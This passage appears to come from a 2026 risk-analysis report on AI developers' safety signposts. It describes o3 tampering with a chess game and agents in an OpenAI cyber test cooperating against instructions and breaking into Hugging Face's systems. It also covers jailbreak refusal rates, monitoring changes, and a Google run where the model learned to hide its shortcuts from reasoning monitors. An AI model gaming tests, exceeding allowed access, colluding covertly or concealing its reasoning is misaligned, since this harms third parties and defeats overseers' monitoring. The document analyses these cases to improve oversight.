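A key assumptions check before the tests might have helped. The tests relied on the assumption that a model unable to solve a task would fail quietly inside its test system, and there was already evidence against this. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which models had to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs and never won fairly. The cyber test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks beforehand and asked what a persistent model would do with them.

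The company could have asked that question before the incident, since the chess results and the framework's own warning both dated from 2025. The answer may not have changed anything, though. Anthropic and Meta seem to have trusted the same premise, since both later said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

The agents' cooperation would have been harder to foresee. They were working on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, yet they divided up the work and shared what they found. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which agents were allowed to collaborate. A team that pictured the agents as students taking an exam in separate rooms would have considered only what each could do alone. The payments team runs a similar risk when it evaluates a single copy of its agent, although its copies would act together without communicating.

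OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning runs that involve tool use by models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June they had to justify stopping the test. The company will stop some harmless work as a result, which is reasonable if an intrusion does far more harm than a pause.

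OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company tuned its monitors during the investigation to recognise the behaviour it had just found, and it does not say how much of that tuning is in the current version. An incident that looks different would test the monitoring more fairly.

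### Astra and the signpost of 2025

Astra was not involved in the intrusion, but it is the best public test of whether a developer's signpost works, because OpenAI had written down the threshold and the response well before any model approached that threshold.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model has "Critical" cyber ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. If a model reached that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

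| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Published the threshold and the response |
| February 2026 | Released the first model it treated as having "High" cyber ability, one level lower |
| 6 August 2026 | Concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra |
| 18 August 2026 | Announced that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August 2026 | Restarted a large training run that it had put on hold |
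| 1 September 2026 | Confirmed the "Critical" level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

The written threshold gave almost 16 months' notice, the lower level about six, and the tests of Astra itself only days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached its conclusion overnight, after evaluations "over the past few days".

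The signpost worked in that it led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra before the company was sure of its finding. OpenAI announced the finding the next day. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had separately paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

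However, OpenAI used the notice poorly. It had not delivered the promised update when Astra reached the threshold, so it had to work out what "Critical" safeguards should be while developing a model that might need them. This gap was foreseeable, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response to the Critical level.

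It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The rule called for a halt until safeguards were specified, but OpenAI paused only part of the work. The company can reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule the level out, and that it had the safeguards by the time it confirmed the level. The text supports both readings because the rule depends on a standard nobody has written, so OpenAI decides for itself when it has complied. Its 2023 framework was stricter on paper, allowing further development only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or below.

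OpenAI could have decided in February who was allowed to stop a training run and how isolated the test systems had to be. Both questions became urgent in July. Waiting to write a standard was still defensible, since one written in February might have been wrong for a model that did not yet exist.

OpenAI also had trouble measuring how far past the threshold Astra was. The model scored 100 percent on one benchmark of cyber ability, and it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A developer that relies on a test as a signpost needs a replacement ready before a model reaches the top score.

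OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these attempts were typical, 85 in every 1,000 would still get past the model itself, which is why the company added other layers of protection. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. This is encouraging about a repeat of that incident but weaker evidence about a new one, since OpenAI had concentrated on this kind of restriction when it trained Astra.

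The order of events also shows a limit of thresholds based on ability. The intrusion came almost four weeks before OpenAI identified a possible "Critical" model, and the company had rated Sol only "High". That level of ability was enough for an intrusion once the models had weak safeguards, unsolvable tasks and a way out. Developers therefore also need signposts for the conditions around a model, such as the first time any agent reaches a network it was told not to use.

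### Google's silent shortcuts

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, staff or software can read the reasoning for signs of cheating, which gives developers a useful check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post that accompanied a new model, describes a training run in which Google accidentally weakened this check. Google had applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

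The run was small and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's fuller safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the finished work associated with cheating rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

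At the start, the model left 11 of every 100 shortcuts unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, those 100 would have become 126 by the end, with 46 unmentioned. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen mentioned shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that training was going well. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

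Google already knew of this danger without a horizon scan. OpenAI researchers had reported in March 2025 that penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, and Google DeepMind's safety team was working on the subject too (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). The company knew not to penalise reasoning but did so by mistake. A premortem about careless training might have helped, but only if it had led somebody to build an automatic check that the penalty could not reach the reasoning.

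Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on key assumptions in its assessment of loss of control. For an assumption such as "the model's reasoning reveals its shortcuts", the signpost would compare the number of shortcuts a model mentions with the number inspectors find in its finished work. If the first number fell while the second held steady or rose, staff would stop the run and investigate. Google's figures followed this pattern, and the 2025 research had already given developers reason to watch for it.
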